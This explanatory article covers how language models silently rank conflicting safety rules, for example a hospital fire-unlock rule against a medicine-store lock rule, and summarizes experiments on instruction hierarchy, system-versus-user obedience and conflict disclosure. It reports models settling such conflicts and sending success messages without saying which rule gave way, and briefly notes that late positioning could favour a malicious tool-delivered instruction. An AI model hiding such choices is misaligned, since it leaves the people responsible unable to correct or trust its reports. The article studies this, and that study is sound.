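# Hidden priorities when language models formalize or apply conflicting safety requirements

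## How a model can settle a conflict between two safety rules without saying so

Safety requirements state what a system must or must not do. People write most of them in ordinary language, and often several people, such as a fire officer, a pharmacist, a lawyer and an engineer, write them separately. Requirements can conflict, so that in some situation no behaviour satisfies all of those that apply. Large language models handle safety requirements in two ways. In direct application, the model reads the requirements and then acts or answers under them. In formalization, the model translates them into a formal specification, written in a language with exact meaning such as logic or program code, so that another program can check it. Researchers call this autoformalization when a model does the translation.

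When a language model formalizes or applies safety requirements that conflict, it usually still produces an output, which puts one requirement ahead of another. If nobody stated this ranking and the model does not report it, the ranking is a hidden priority.

### A door with two rules

Suppose a hospital with electronically controlled doors has two rules. Under Rule A, all doors shall unlock when a sensor detects smoke. Under Rule B, the medicine-store door shall stay locked unless a pharmacist opens it.

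Rule A resembles rules for real buildings. A fire-prevention bulletin from the University of California, San Francisco requires exit doors that normally open after a 15-second delay to unlock immediately when the fire alarm goes off. Rule B is the kind of rule any pharmacy would want.

The two rules conflict in only one situation. When there is no smoke and no pharmacist, B requires the store to be locked and A does not apply. When a pharmacist is opening the door and there is no smoke, neither rule requires anything. When there is smoke and a pharmacist is opening the door, A requires it to be unlocked and B allows that. But when there is smoke and no pharmacist, A requires the door to be unlocked and B requires it to be locked, so both rules cannot be satisfied.

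Rules like these can coexist for years because different people own them and test them on different days. *Why Fire Alarm and Lockdown Systems Remain Disconnected in K-12 Schools*, an article in the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch, describes how this happens in schools. A fire alarm contractor checks the horns and pull stations, a security integrator checks the access control, and both sign off, but nobody checks what the door hardware does if a lockdown and a fire alarm coincide. The article is a practitioner's account, not a survey, but the mechanism is plausible.

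### The model at the controls

Chat models receive their input as a series of messages, each with a role. The system message contains standing instructions from the operator, the organisation that deploys the model. User messages come from whoever is talking to the model. Tool output is what another program returns when the model calls it, for instance to read a sensor.

Suppose the hospital puts rules A and B in the system message and gives the model a tool that locks and unlocks doors. One night, the tool output shows smoke on the ground floor and no pharmacist on duty. The model might unlock every door, including the medicine store, and tell the duty desk that it has carried out the fire procedure. Or it might leave the medicine store locked, unlock every other door, and send the same message. The model gives priority to rule A in the first case and rule B in the second, but the duty desk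 can't tell from the message which rule it followed. The model could have disclosed this by adding a sentence saying that the rules conflicted and which one it followed.

There is good evidence that models often resolve conflicting instructions without saying so, though it comes from writing tasks rather than safety rules. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks with contradictory constraints, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also contain at least ten. When the instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text to meet some of the constraints, without mentioning the others, in 97.5% of cases. Even Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which did best, alerted the user in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in 9% it resolved the conflict itself and said so.

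Agent tasks, where the model has to call a tool or write a file, are closer to the door example. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) included such tasks in a study of 14 open-weight models. Among the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% flagged the conflict or hedged about it. The study counted these replies with keyword patterns, which can miss unusual wording, but they would have to miss a great many to change the finding that such replies were rare. Models might disclose a conflict more readily when it involves a fire than when it involves a sentence count or a file path, but neither study settles this.

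### The model as translator

The model can write a specification for the door controller with three true-or-false variables: *s* for smoke, *p* for a pharmacist opening the door, and *k* for the medicine-store door being locked. With → for "implies" and ¬ for "not", rule A becomes s → ¬k and rule B becomes ¬p → k. This if-then form is standard. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) encodes most of the safety requirements of a dialysis machine this way.

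A model that has both rules in front of it could hand back any of the following.

| Translation | Formal specification | Door in smoke, no pharmacist | Rule that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | s → ¬k, and ¬p → k | No permitted position | Neither |
| Add an exception to B | s → ¬k, and (¬p and ¬s) → k | Unlocked | A |
| Add an exception to A | (s and p) → ¬k, and ¬p → k | Locked | B |
| Weight the rules | Breaking A costs *a*, breaking B costs *b*; keep the total cost as low as possible | Unlocked if *a* > *b*, locked if *b* > *a* | The heavier one |
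| Omit one | Only s → ¬k, or only ¬p → k | Unlocked, or locked | The one that remains |

In English, B with its exception requires the medicine-store door to stay locked unless a pharmacist opens it or a sensor detects smoke. This is a sensible rule that many hospitals would choose, but the head of pharmacy never wrote it.

*Synthetic Programming Elicitation for Text-to-Code in Very Low-Resource Programming and Formal Languages* (2024) gives the usual definition of hard and soft clauses: hard clauses must hold, each soft clause carries a weight, and the solver looks for the solution that satisfies every hard clause and the greatest total weight of soft ones. If A and B are both soft, locking the door in smoke loses weight *a* and unlocking it loses *b*. With only two rules, only the order of the weights matters, so weights of 5 and 4 give the same result as 1,000 and 1. But suppose A weighs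 5, B weighs 4, and a third rule, C, weighs 2 and also requires the door to be locked. Locking the door now loses 5 and unlocking it loses 6, so the door stays locked even though A is still the heaviest single rule. Whoever chose the weights may not have intended this, and the same can happen wherever a program adds up weighted goals, including in reward functions.

Omitting a rule does more damage than adding an exception to it, because the rule also stops applying where the two rules don't conflict. If the model drops B, the medicine store opens in a fire, but nothing keeps it locked on an ordinary night. If the model drops A, the door need not unlock in smoke even when a pharmacist is present. Because an omission affects more situations, a tester has more chances to notice it.

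### What a solver returns for each translation

The program that checks such formulas is typically an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which determines whether a set of formulas over numbers and true-or-false variables can all hold at once. The "theories" define what symbols such as "<" mean. *SaDe* (2021) gives the example of "x < y" and "y < x", which an SMT solver can detect as contradictory but a purely logical solver cannot, because it has no definition of "<". Z3, a widely used SMT solver from Microsoft Research, returns one of three results, according to *Bounded Invariant Checking for Stateflow* (2022): "sat", with values that make every formula true; "unsat", with a subset of the formulas that cannot all hold together, known as an unsat core; or "unknown".

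When the solver receives the keep-both translation and the two facts of the bad night, s true and p false, rule A forces *k* to be false and rule B forces it to be true. The solver therefore returns unsat, with a core containing A, B and the two facts. The people who wrote the rules can then see which ones conflict. The query must include the two facts because, given only the rules, the solver returns sat, with a quiet night and a locked door as its example.

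The same query finds no contradiction in the other translations. The solver returns sat with the door unlocked when the exception is added to B, and sat with the door locked when it is added to A. It also returns sat when one rule is missing. In a weighted specification, the best solution has a penalty above zero, which reveals the conflict only to someone who checks the penalty. These results are all correct, because the model settled the conflict while translating, before any check ran, and so produced consistent specifications. To find that decision, someone has to compare the formulas with the original sentences, and the head of pharmacy probably can't read the formulas.

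A system can also detect a conflict and then resolve it without recording how. *AutoIoT* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a smart-home system in which a language model writes automation rules and helps turn them into code for Maude, a formal verification tool. In one example, one rule turns a desk lamp off when there is no motion and another turns it on at 20:00. Maude searches for reachable states in which rules clash. If it finds one, the system passes the conflict to the model and instructs it to modify the rules to remove the conflict. The output format has a trigger and an action for each new rule, but no field for which of the old rules gave way or why. This hardly matters for a desk lamp, but the design has no separate handling for higher-stakes cases, such as a medicine store.

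Other designers made the choice visible. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a rule language with an explicit "unless" for exceptions. In one example, one rule requires a care robot to call emergency support within two minutes if the user has fallen, and another forbids the call within that time if the emergency level is low. The tool shows the ethicists and lawyers who own the rules a scenario in which they clash, and suggests two repairs, each with a justification. A repair can add, combine, remove or modify rules. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) likewise lets a model propose repairs to smart-home rules but requires human approval before any change takes effect. An exception becomes a problem when a model adds it without the rule owners' knowledge.

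### Conflict, ambiguity and failure to carry out a rule

Two other problems look much like a conflict from outside.

In a conflict, each rule is clear, but in some situation no behaviour complies with all of them. Requirements engineers know this pattern well. *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a mine pump that must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane. The two goals are compatible unless high water and methane occur together, a circumstance the paper calls a boundary condition. For the door, the boundary condition is smoke without a pharmacist. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) calls much the same thing a "situational conflict" and adds that stakeholders need to resolve it if the situation can really occur.

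A single rule can be ambiguous if it has several readings. For example, a rule that dialysis fluid must stay between 33 °C and 40 °C doesn't specify whether the endpoints are allowed. In Hall and Eiers's illustration, repeated translations of such a range include both endpoints, exclude both, or include only the upper one. The word "unlock" in the door example is also ambiguous. It may mean that anyone can walk in, or only that people inside can get out. On the narrower reading, a suitable lock could keep the store shut to the corridor and still let people escape, which would remove the conflict. A model that adopts this reading without saying so settles the conflict without ranking the two rules. (From here on, "unlocked" means open to anyone.) Ambiguity and conflict are hard enough to tell apart that He and colleagues had annotators check the distinction. A limit of 150 to 200 words beside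 a demand to be "brief" did not count as a clear conflict, because "brief" has no definite length.

Hall and Eiers warn that a model may silently commit to one reading of an ambiguous requirement, and *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) makes the broader point that a language model's translation is not guaranteed to capture what the writer intended. Both make hidden priorities in formal specifications plausible, but neither shows a model ranking two clear rules against each other.

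A system has simply failed to carry out a rule if some action would have satisfied every rule and the system did not take it. For example, if there is smoke and a pharmacist is opening the door, but the door stays locked, no other rule has outranked rule A. The model may have overlooked A or sent a malformed command. When the rules do conflict, a locked door could mean either that the model gave B priority or that it tried to follow A and failed. Testing each rule alone first, as Laddha and colleagues do in one of their experiments, helps distinguish these cases. If the model reliably unlocks the store when A is its only rule, a locked door under both rules is much better evidence that it gave B priority.

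### Why the people responsible need to know

One could object that the model may well choose correctly and has no need to state the obvious, since most people would put escape from a fire above preventing the theft of medicines.

When a model settles a conflict between two safety rules without saying so, the people responsible for those rules lose the chance to take precautions. Suppose one rule says a drug storeroom must unlock in a fire, and another says it must stay locked unless a pharmacist is present. If the fire officer knew that the room would stay locked, a break-glass release beside the door would solve the problem cheaply. If the head of pharmacy knew that it would open, the dangerous drugs could go into a safe inside the room. Neither will think of these precautions while they believe their own rule always holds, and a report of success confirms that belief. Ordinary testing won't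 correct it either, because a fire drill in working hours, with a pharmacist at the door, passes whichever rule the model put first. And if the ranking depends on an accident of the prompt, someone tidying up the system message may reverse it without changing a word of either rule.

Researchers suspect that three factors decide which rule wins. The first is a position effect, where the winner changes only because the rules appear in a different place in the input, so swapping the lines for A and B would change whether the door is bolted. The second is a learned preference, a tendency to favour a rule for its content regardless of its position or stated rank. For example, a model that has learned to put lives before property might open the door under almost any prompt. The third is instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to rank messages by source, usually system over developer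 over user over tool output. This would favour a rule in the system message over one from a user, but it doesn't resolve the conflict when the hospital puts both rules in the system message.

The factor that decides which instruction a model follows has differed between early studies. Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in the same message and found that models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) assigned models two opposing roles of equal standing, such as buyer and seller, and found that the order of the roles mattered little compared with which roles they were.

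## Learned preferences between constraints: the Control Illusion experiments

To test for a learned preference, researchers give a model two incompatible constraints, rank one above the other, then swap the ranks and see whether the model changes which constraint it follows. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on six models from 2024.

### How the test works

The researchers started with 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. To each task they added two constraints that no reply could satisfy together, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. They used six such pairs, all simple enough for a program to check. Each constraint in a pair was the primary one, which should win, in half of the items, making 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 test items. Every item also had a second version that put the same conflict in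 a longer, more realistic brief.

The researchers put the primary constraint in the system message, and the task and the rival constraint in the user message. One variant repeated the task in both messages. Another added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message. In one control condition, the model received only one constraint. In the other, both constraints appeared in the user message with no ranking, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders.

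With a single constraint, the models complied 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, they followed the primary one in far fewer replies. Averaged over all the arrangements, the rate was 9.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, 10.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 16.4% for Llama 3.1 70B, 29.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40.8% for GPT-4o and 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Newer models have since superseded all six.

### Telling obedience from preference

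Every reply satisfies only the primary constraint, only the secondary one, or neither. Geng and colleagues call the three shares R1, R2 and R3. Their Priority Adherence Ratio leaves out the replies that satisfied neither:

PAR = R1 / (R1 + R2)

Suppose the system message asks for lowercase and the user asks for capitals. Out of 100 replies, 72 are all lowercase, 8 are all capitals and 20 mix the two. R1 is 0.72, R2 is 0.08, and PAR is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. An operator who looked only at PAR would conclude that the model respects its system message.

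When the constraints are swapped, the system message requires capitals and the user message requires lowercase. The model again writes 72 replies in lowercase and 8 in capitals, but PAR drops to 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10. The model appeared to follow the system message the first time only because that message happened to require what the model already preferred. Over both assignments, R1 and R2 are each 0.40 and PAR is 0.50, the score of a model that ignores the ranking.

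Constraint Bias measures the preference directly. It uses the control condition in which both constraints stand in one message with no ranking. If Rc1 and Rc2 are the shares of replies that follow constraints 1 and 2, then

CB = (Rc1 − Rc2) / (Rc1 + Rc2)

With lowercase as constraint 1 and the same invented counts, CB is (0.72 − 0.08) / 0.80 = 0.80. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 or −1 means the same constraint always wins. At 0.5, the favoured constraint wins three times as often as the other.

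Three invented models show why a tester needs both measures. The first two numeric columns give the share of lowercase replies among those that satisfied either constraint.

| Invented model | System asks for lowercase | System asks for capitals | PAR over both | CB with no ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers lowercase | 90% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Follows the system message | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0 |
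| Follows the user message | 10% | 90% | 0.1 | 0 |

The table also shows that a preference for content cannot by itself pull PAR below 50% when both assignments count equally, because it lowers the score in one assignment as much as it raises it in the other. Yet Qwen2.5 7B had a PAR of 14.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 23.6%. When Qwen followed either constraint, it followed the user's about 86% of the time. Something about the user message made Qwen favor it, perhaps its role, its later position or the fact that it also contained the task, but this design can't separate those explanations. GPT-4o mini's PAR of 47.5% is about what a model would score if it ignored the roles.

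The low obedience scores are therefore weak evidence for learned preferences. The control condition with no ranking provides better evidence, and it more closely resembles a case where a hospital puts two conflicting door rules in the same system message.

### Which constraints the models favoured

In that condition, the absolute value of Constraint Bias often exceeded 0.5. All six models favored the same constraint in three of the six pairs.

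| Constraint | Its opposite | Which one the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| All capitals | All lowercase | Lowercase, in all six |
| At least 10 sentences | Fewer than 5 sentences | More sentences, in all six |
| Include "awesome" and "need" | Avoid both words | Avoiding them, in all six |
| At least 300 words | Fewer than 50 words | Qwen2.5 7B strongly favoured short, Llama 3.1 8B long |
| English only | French only | Varied by model |
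| "Like" at least 5 times | "Like" fewer than 2 times | Varied by model |

Some of these apparent preferences may only reflect how models write by default. A blog post about Japan normally runs past ten sentences and has no reason to contain "awesome". A model that overlooked both constraints would often satisfy "avoid these words" by accident, and the program would record a preference for that constraint. The lowercase result is harder to explain this way, because ordinary English capitalizes the first word of each sentence and so satisfies neither constraint.

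The same problem arises with the medicine-store door. If the door starts locked, a model that does nothing complies with the pharmacy rule. To show that the model prefers that rule, a tester would need to start some trials with the door unlocked, so that either both rules require an action or doing nothing favours the other rule.

### Chief executives, journals and majorities

Geng and colleagues also tried ranking the constraints by social standing. They put both in a single user message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern, or one to a paper in *Nature* and the other to a personal blog, or one to a large majority and the other to a minority. They varied both the order and the attribution, so that neither position nor content could favour the higher-status source overall. These are the PAR scores for the three models they tested, in per cent:

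| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

The researchers conclude that social cues influence models more than the system and user roles do, and every social score is higher than the system score in its row. But part of the rise could come from moving both constraints into one message, which removes whatever made the models favor the user's constraint. A fairer benchmark is 50%, the score a model would get by ignoring the labels. By that standard, GPT-4o mini deferred to all three kinds of authority, the chief executive label had little effect on Qwen, and Claude followed the intern about twice as often as the chief executive. Only the majority phrase had a clear effect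 on all three models.

Evidence from inside a model also points to the majority phrase. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) used an enlarged set of the same conflicts to estimate how much each constraint's text contributed to Llama 3.1 8B's choice of its first output token (a word or part of a word). The constraint that was supposed to win contributed at least as much as its rival in 71% of the majority prompts but in only 6.5% of the system-versus-user prompts. The study covers one small model and only the first token of each reply, so it supports the behavioural result but doesn't extend it very far.

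Safety requirements often name their source. If the effect holds for them, phrases like "the fire officer requires" or "most hospitals now require" could change which rule the model prioritizes, even though the writer only meant to record where the rule came from.

### Attempts to enforce the ranking

The emphatic sentence in the system message helped some models much more than others. On the short items, it raised GPT-4o's obedience from 47.0% to 63.8%, the highest score in the main experiment, but Qwen's only from 10.1% to 11.8%.

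Models followed the prioritized constraint more often when the constraints were clearly labelled. In an extended version of the study, the researchers put both constraints in the user message, along with an instruction to follow the first one if they conflicted. Models then followed the first constraint in 19.1% to 46.9% of replies, depending on the model. When the researchers also labelled the two "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and referred to them by those names, the range rose to between 52.4% and 80.7%. An operator with conflicting safety requirements could state the priority and number the rules with little effort, but even the best model failed to follow the prioritized constraint in about one reply in five.

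Geng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, continuing its training on about 3,000 conflict examples mixed with 20,000 general ones. They trained it on four of the six kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two. The model improved on some kinds and not on others, even though the writing tasks were the same in training and testing. The experiment was much smaller than some other efforts to train models in an instruction hierarchy. The group thinks such training probably explains why the two GPT models did best, particularly on language and letter case.

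### Where the preferences might come from

Language models first learn by predicting text, and developers then train them further to follow instructions. Geng and colleagues suggest that preferences common to all six models come from shared design features or from the first stage of training. Most text is in lowercase, for instance. Preferences that differ between models, such as Qwen's for short answers and Llama's for long ones, more likely come from each developer's choices. The researchers offer a similar explanation for the effect of the majority phrase, which is that wide agreement often goes with being right in ordinary writing.

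These explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm them because it covered only finished models. To show that training text causes the lowercase preference, researchers would have to train similar models on different text and compare them. Comparing one model before and after instruction training would at least show whether a preference appears before or during that stage.

In a later paper, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) amplified the internal signals that came from the system's constraint and weakened those from the user's. On the short items, Llama 3.1 70B's obedience to the system message rose from 14.2% to 83.2%. The model could evidently already write the required replies, and the relative strength of the two signals helped determine which constraint it followed. This result leaves open why training had made the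 user's signal stronger.

### What has changed in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the six-pair test, with its Constraint Bias scores, on models from 2026. The closest study in design is *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models on 41 pairs of constraints on format, wording and style. It placed each constraint in the system message in turn and added a control with both in the user message. The weakest model followed the system message's constraint in 10% of conflicts, and the strongest did so in 96%.

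Their control measures how much of this is due to the system message itself. Gemma 4 31B, a recent model, followed the system's constraint 45 percentage points more often than the control predicted. Llama 3.1 8B, which Geng and colleagues had also tested, followed it 29 points less often. The effect of the system role has therefore reversed between some older and newer models, which is a good reason not to quote the 2024 scores as current.

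The subject of the conflict still affected which message the model followed. For Llama 3.1 8B, a simple statistical classifier predicted whether the model would follow the system or the user message with 80% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. Its only inputs were which pair of constraints was in conflict, which message contained which constraint, and how each message introduced its constraint. This is less direct evidence than a Constraint Bias score, because it shows that the model followed the system message more on some subjects than on others, not that it always favoured one constraint over another, such as JSON over plain text.

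Commercial models now score much higher on obedience to system messages. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on system rules that a user tries to override. The models followed the rules 84.6% of the time on average, with GPT 5.4 at 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.1%. However, the benchmark gives no bias score, so it can't show how much of this compliance comes from the system message's authority and how much from the model's existing preference for what the rule requires. For example, a model that already prefers not to disparage competitors will pass a test in which the system message forbids disparagement and the user asks for it.

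Some models did worse in other recent tests. In *OctoBench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, the system message banned emoji and the user asked for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the ban every time, while Claude Opus 4.5, from the same developer, obeyed it half the time. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, reports that Qwen3-VL-32B's score on format rules fell from 35.7 to 1.2 when the user contradicted them.

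### From letter case to safety rules

Geng and colleagues left safety rules out of their test because checking them would have needed a much more complicated method. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also leave open whether their results extend to safety-critical conflicts. Preferences between safety rules could be weaker than preferences about letter case, because a model can weigh the risks of fire and theft but has little besides habit to guide a choice between capitals and lowercase, where nothing is at stake. They could also be stronger, because developers deliberately train models on questions of harm.

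When a rule concerns actions, its content clearly affects whether models obey it. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, models kept to limits on topic and stance 93.8% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one specific tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. An average score for following the system message would therefore be a poor guide to whether a model will obey a particular rule, such as one about a door.

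Studies of values are closer to safety in subject matter, though they test opinions and judgments rather than operating rules. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, dilemmas that set one value against another, such as security against personal freedom. They compared the answers with the same models' answers to an abstract questionnaire. Benevolence (care for people one is close to) and tradition were more important in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity was less important for nine. Security, the value nearest to safety, showed no consistent shift. How much a model says it values safety in general is thus a poor predictor of which rule it will put first in a particular case.

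The prompt could also change the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to argue for one side, as a security official or a civil-rights activist might, the values it expressed moved towards that side. For 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest when the assigned role supported the value, lower with no role and lowest when the role opposed it. Similarly, a hospital that introduces its model as a "security assistant" might make it favour locked doors more, even if neither rule changes. This is a conjecture, because the models in the study only wrote arguments.

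Models also differ in how they weigh the same considerations. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) had 21 models choose the better of two answers and also compare the answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and correctness. Two models were excluded because their comparisons depended heavily on the order of the answers. Among the other 19, even when two models chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the separate comparisons. The estimated weight given to each quality differed between models but stayed much the same within a model when the data were split. If safety rules work similarly, replacing one model with another could change which rule takes priority even though both understand the rules in the same way.

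A model also may not have a single ranking at all. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that choices across seven models and four tasks were often circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A mixture of several rankings often explained the choices better than one ranking with random error. With three or more safety rules, a tester therefore can't safely infer the result for one pair from the results for the others.

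Writing the intended ranking into the prompt may not determine which rule the model follows either. *CLASH* (Lee et al., 2026) studied high-stakes dilemmas and found that how far a model can be steered towards a value correlates with how much it already prefers that value. Suppose a hospital tells its model that the fire rule outranks the pharmacy rule, and the model opens the door in every test. The instruction may have worked, or the model may have preferred the fire rule from the start. Reversing the stated ranking in a simulation would show which, because a model that still opens the door was never following the ranking.

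## Position, role and label: the WhoWins experiments

Geng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B usually followed the user's constraint over the one in the system message, but their design couldn't show why. A system message normally differs from a user message in three ways: it comes first in the input, it has its own chat role, and its wording often labels it as the operator's policy. Any of the three could be the reason a model ignores it. Laddha and colleagues built a benchmark, WhoWins, that varies the three separately while keeping the text of each instruction the same.

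### How the benchmark works

Each WhoWins scenario has a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. The 1,080 scenarios cover five kinds of decision: which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format some output, what order to run three steps in, and whether to carry out a restricted action. A program determines which instruction the model followed from its tool calls or output, so no other language model acts as judge.

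The options are deliberately arbitrary. In one scenario the model has to store temporary files, and the instructions name five folders, /scratch/a to /scratch/e. Nothing about the task favours any of them, so if the model consistently follows one instruction, the cause is probably the way that instruction reached it. Each source also names each option equally often, which cancels out most of any remaining learned preference between options. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed every batch.

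The instructions come from five sources: the operator, a project configuration file, the user, a tool result, and a note the model supposedly saved in an earlier session. The operator's policy and the project configuration are both in the system message. The saved note is a user message with a line that labels it.

In one trial, the model has to write a response for a web service, and five sources each specify a different format for the field names. The system message contains the operator's policy, which requires camelCase, followed by the project configuration, which requires PascalCase. The user then asks for kebab-case, and a tool result specifies SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE. The task comes next, and a saved note at the end specifies snake_case. Qwen3-8B called the configuration tool again and then followed the tool result, which should have ranked last under the usual instruction hierarchy.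 However, the second call had returned the same line, which made it the latest instruction in the model's context.

A trial like this can't show which factor mattered, so most of the experiments use pairs of instructions and change only one factor. To separate the effects of role and label, the researchers sent the operator's policy either in the real system message or in a user message, with the same wording and the same label line. They also placed it before or after the competing instruction. If the policy wins less often as a system message than as labelled user text in the same position, the label can't be the cause of the difference.

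The 14 models are from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and OpenAI's gpt-oss family. The 12 Qwen models can run with or without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The two gpt-oss models always reason. The study treats each model with thinking on or off as a separate "model-mode", which gives 26 model-modes. Together they produced 1,887,356 scored replies.

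Most of the figures are shares of *decided* replies. In a conflict between sources, a decided reply carries out an option that exactly one source asked for. These shares therefore leave out replies that take no action, give two answers, do something no source asked for, or produce output the program can't classify. They also leave out unusable replies, such as those that hit the length limit. In the main experiment, which set the sources against each other in pairs, threes and fives, 46% to 86% of usable replies were decided, depending on the model-mode.

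### The same two lines in one message or two

When two conflicting lines were in one message, models followed the first line in 72.42% to 94.66% of decided replies. That range was only 22.95% to 62.65% when the same lines were in separate messages. The first line's share fell in all 26 model-modes, by 20 to 61 percentage points.

The largest drop was in Qwen3.5-9B with thinking on. It followed the first line in 86% of decided replies when both lines were in one message, but in 25% when each line had its own message. The wording and order were the same in both cases. A developer who splits a long prompt into two messages could unintentionally reverse which instruction the model follows.

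This test used the user's instruction and the saved note, but the results were much the same for the two lines inside the system message, where the second line won only 10.80% to 36.21% of decided replies. That setup is the closest match to a hospital that puts the fire rule and the pharmacy rule in one system message, although file paths and field names don't involve safety.

When the two instructions were in separate messages, the later one tended to win, at least on Qwen. Its advantage on Qwen 3 shrank by 17 to 29 points when both instructions came before the task. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may read an instruction that follows the task as a correction to it. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't establish this, and they don't explain why the first instruction does so well when both are in the same message.

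### How much the system message protects a policy

Operators usually put their policy in the system message at the start of the conversation. The table shows how often models followed that policy over a conflicting later instruction from the user, a tool or a saved note. The last column gives the results when instructions from those three sources conflicted with each other, in both orders.

| Family | Policy wins, decided replies | Policy wins, all usable replies | Later line wins when no policy competes |
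|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6.07% to 17.35% | 4.80% to 14.24% | 69.36% to 89.05% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 11.66% to 41.50% | 9.41% to 35.39% | 59.77% to 80.52% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.94% | 34.57% | 57.86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.73% | 51.03% | 51.37% |

On Qwen 3, the operator's policy did worse than an early line from any of the other three sources, so its place in the system message did nothing to offset the disadvantage of coming first. The policy did much better on the gpt-oss models. This fits their training in an instruction hierarchy, because there the policy goes in the developer message, which ranks above the user's. But gpt-oss also uses a different chat format, and the family has only two models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

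The choice of which replies to count matters most for gpt-oss. Of the gpt-oss-20b replies that followed one of the two instructions, 63% followed the operator, but only about a third of all its usable replies did. These percentages imply that, of every 100 usable replies, about 35 followed the operator, 20 followed the competing instruction and 45 followed neither. Many gpt-oss replies took no action, most often because the model asked for content it thought was missing.

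Which figure is more useful depends on the application. A door controller that asks a question while smoke spreads through the building leaves the door locked, just as if it had followed the pharmacy rule. In other settings, stopping to ask would be the best response to a conflict, but a rate based on decided replies doesn't count it as a success.

In tasks that required a tool call or a file write, models followed the policy less often when it was in the real system message than when the same text, including its label, was sent as a user message. This happened in every model-mode, with gaps ranging from 6.41 to 48.75 points. Even gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, whose training was supposed to favour the system role, followed the policy 11 and 14 points less often when it was in the system message.

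Laddha and colleagues caution that the role itself may not be the cause. All three chat formats put the tool definitions in the system or developer part of the input, so a policy in the real system message is next to those definitions, while the labelled version comes after them. In formatting tasks, which offer no tools, no model showed a clear drop in any mode tested.

The tool definitions probably aren't the whole explanation, because tasks about the order of steps or a restricted action also offer tools. In those tasks, the developer role raised the policy's share on the gpt-oss models by 19 and 26 points. To find out whether the system message protects a rule, an operator would need to test it with the tools and kind of action the real application uses.

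Moving the policy to the end helped where the chat format allowed it. On Qwen 3, a system message placed after the competing line won 20 to 48 percentage points more often than one placed before it, though it won a majority in only three of ten combinations of model and mode. On both gpt-oss models, a late developer message won about 88% of decided replies. Qwen 3.5's chat format accepts a system message only at the start. A late position would also help a malicious instruction that reached the model through a tool.

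The gpt-oss models followed an early policy less often when the instructions looked more like real ones. For 50 of the tool and file-write scenarios, the researchers placed each instruction in the middle of ordinary text, such as a 200-word operator prompt or a page of dated notes. The rate fell from 85% to 70% for gpt-oss-120b and from 76% to 46% for gpt-oss-20b. Among the Qwen models, Qwen3.5-122B with thinking off dropped from 47% to 15%, but several other combinations of model and thinking mode followed the policy more often when the instructions were surrounded by other text.

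### Declaring the priority outright

If position and role are unreliable, an operator could state which rule takes priority. One WhoWins experiment tested this by giving each of two instructions a priority number from 1 to 6 and adding a rule to the system message that lower numbers take precedence. Each number appeared equally often on the first instruction and the second.

Models followed the declared ranking in 50.78% to 98.51% of decided replies. The smallest Qwen models did little better than chance, and larger models generally did better. How far apart the two numbers were made little difference in itself. These are some of the results, in per cent:

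| Model | Thinking | Followed the ranking, decided replies | Followed the ranking, all usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 70.29 | 56.89 |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 77.41 | 52.03 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 93.91 | 82.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 98.51 | 87.08 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Off | 75.67 | 64.11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | On | 95.44 | 79.06 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Always on | 91.54 | 47.89 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Always on | 94.26 | 72.04 |

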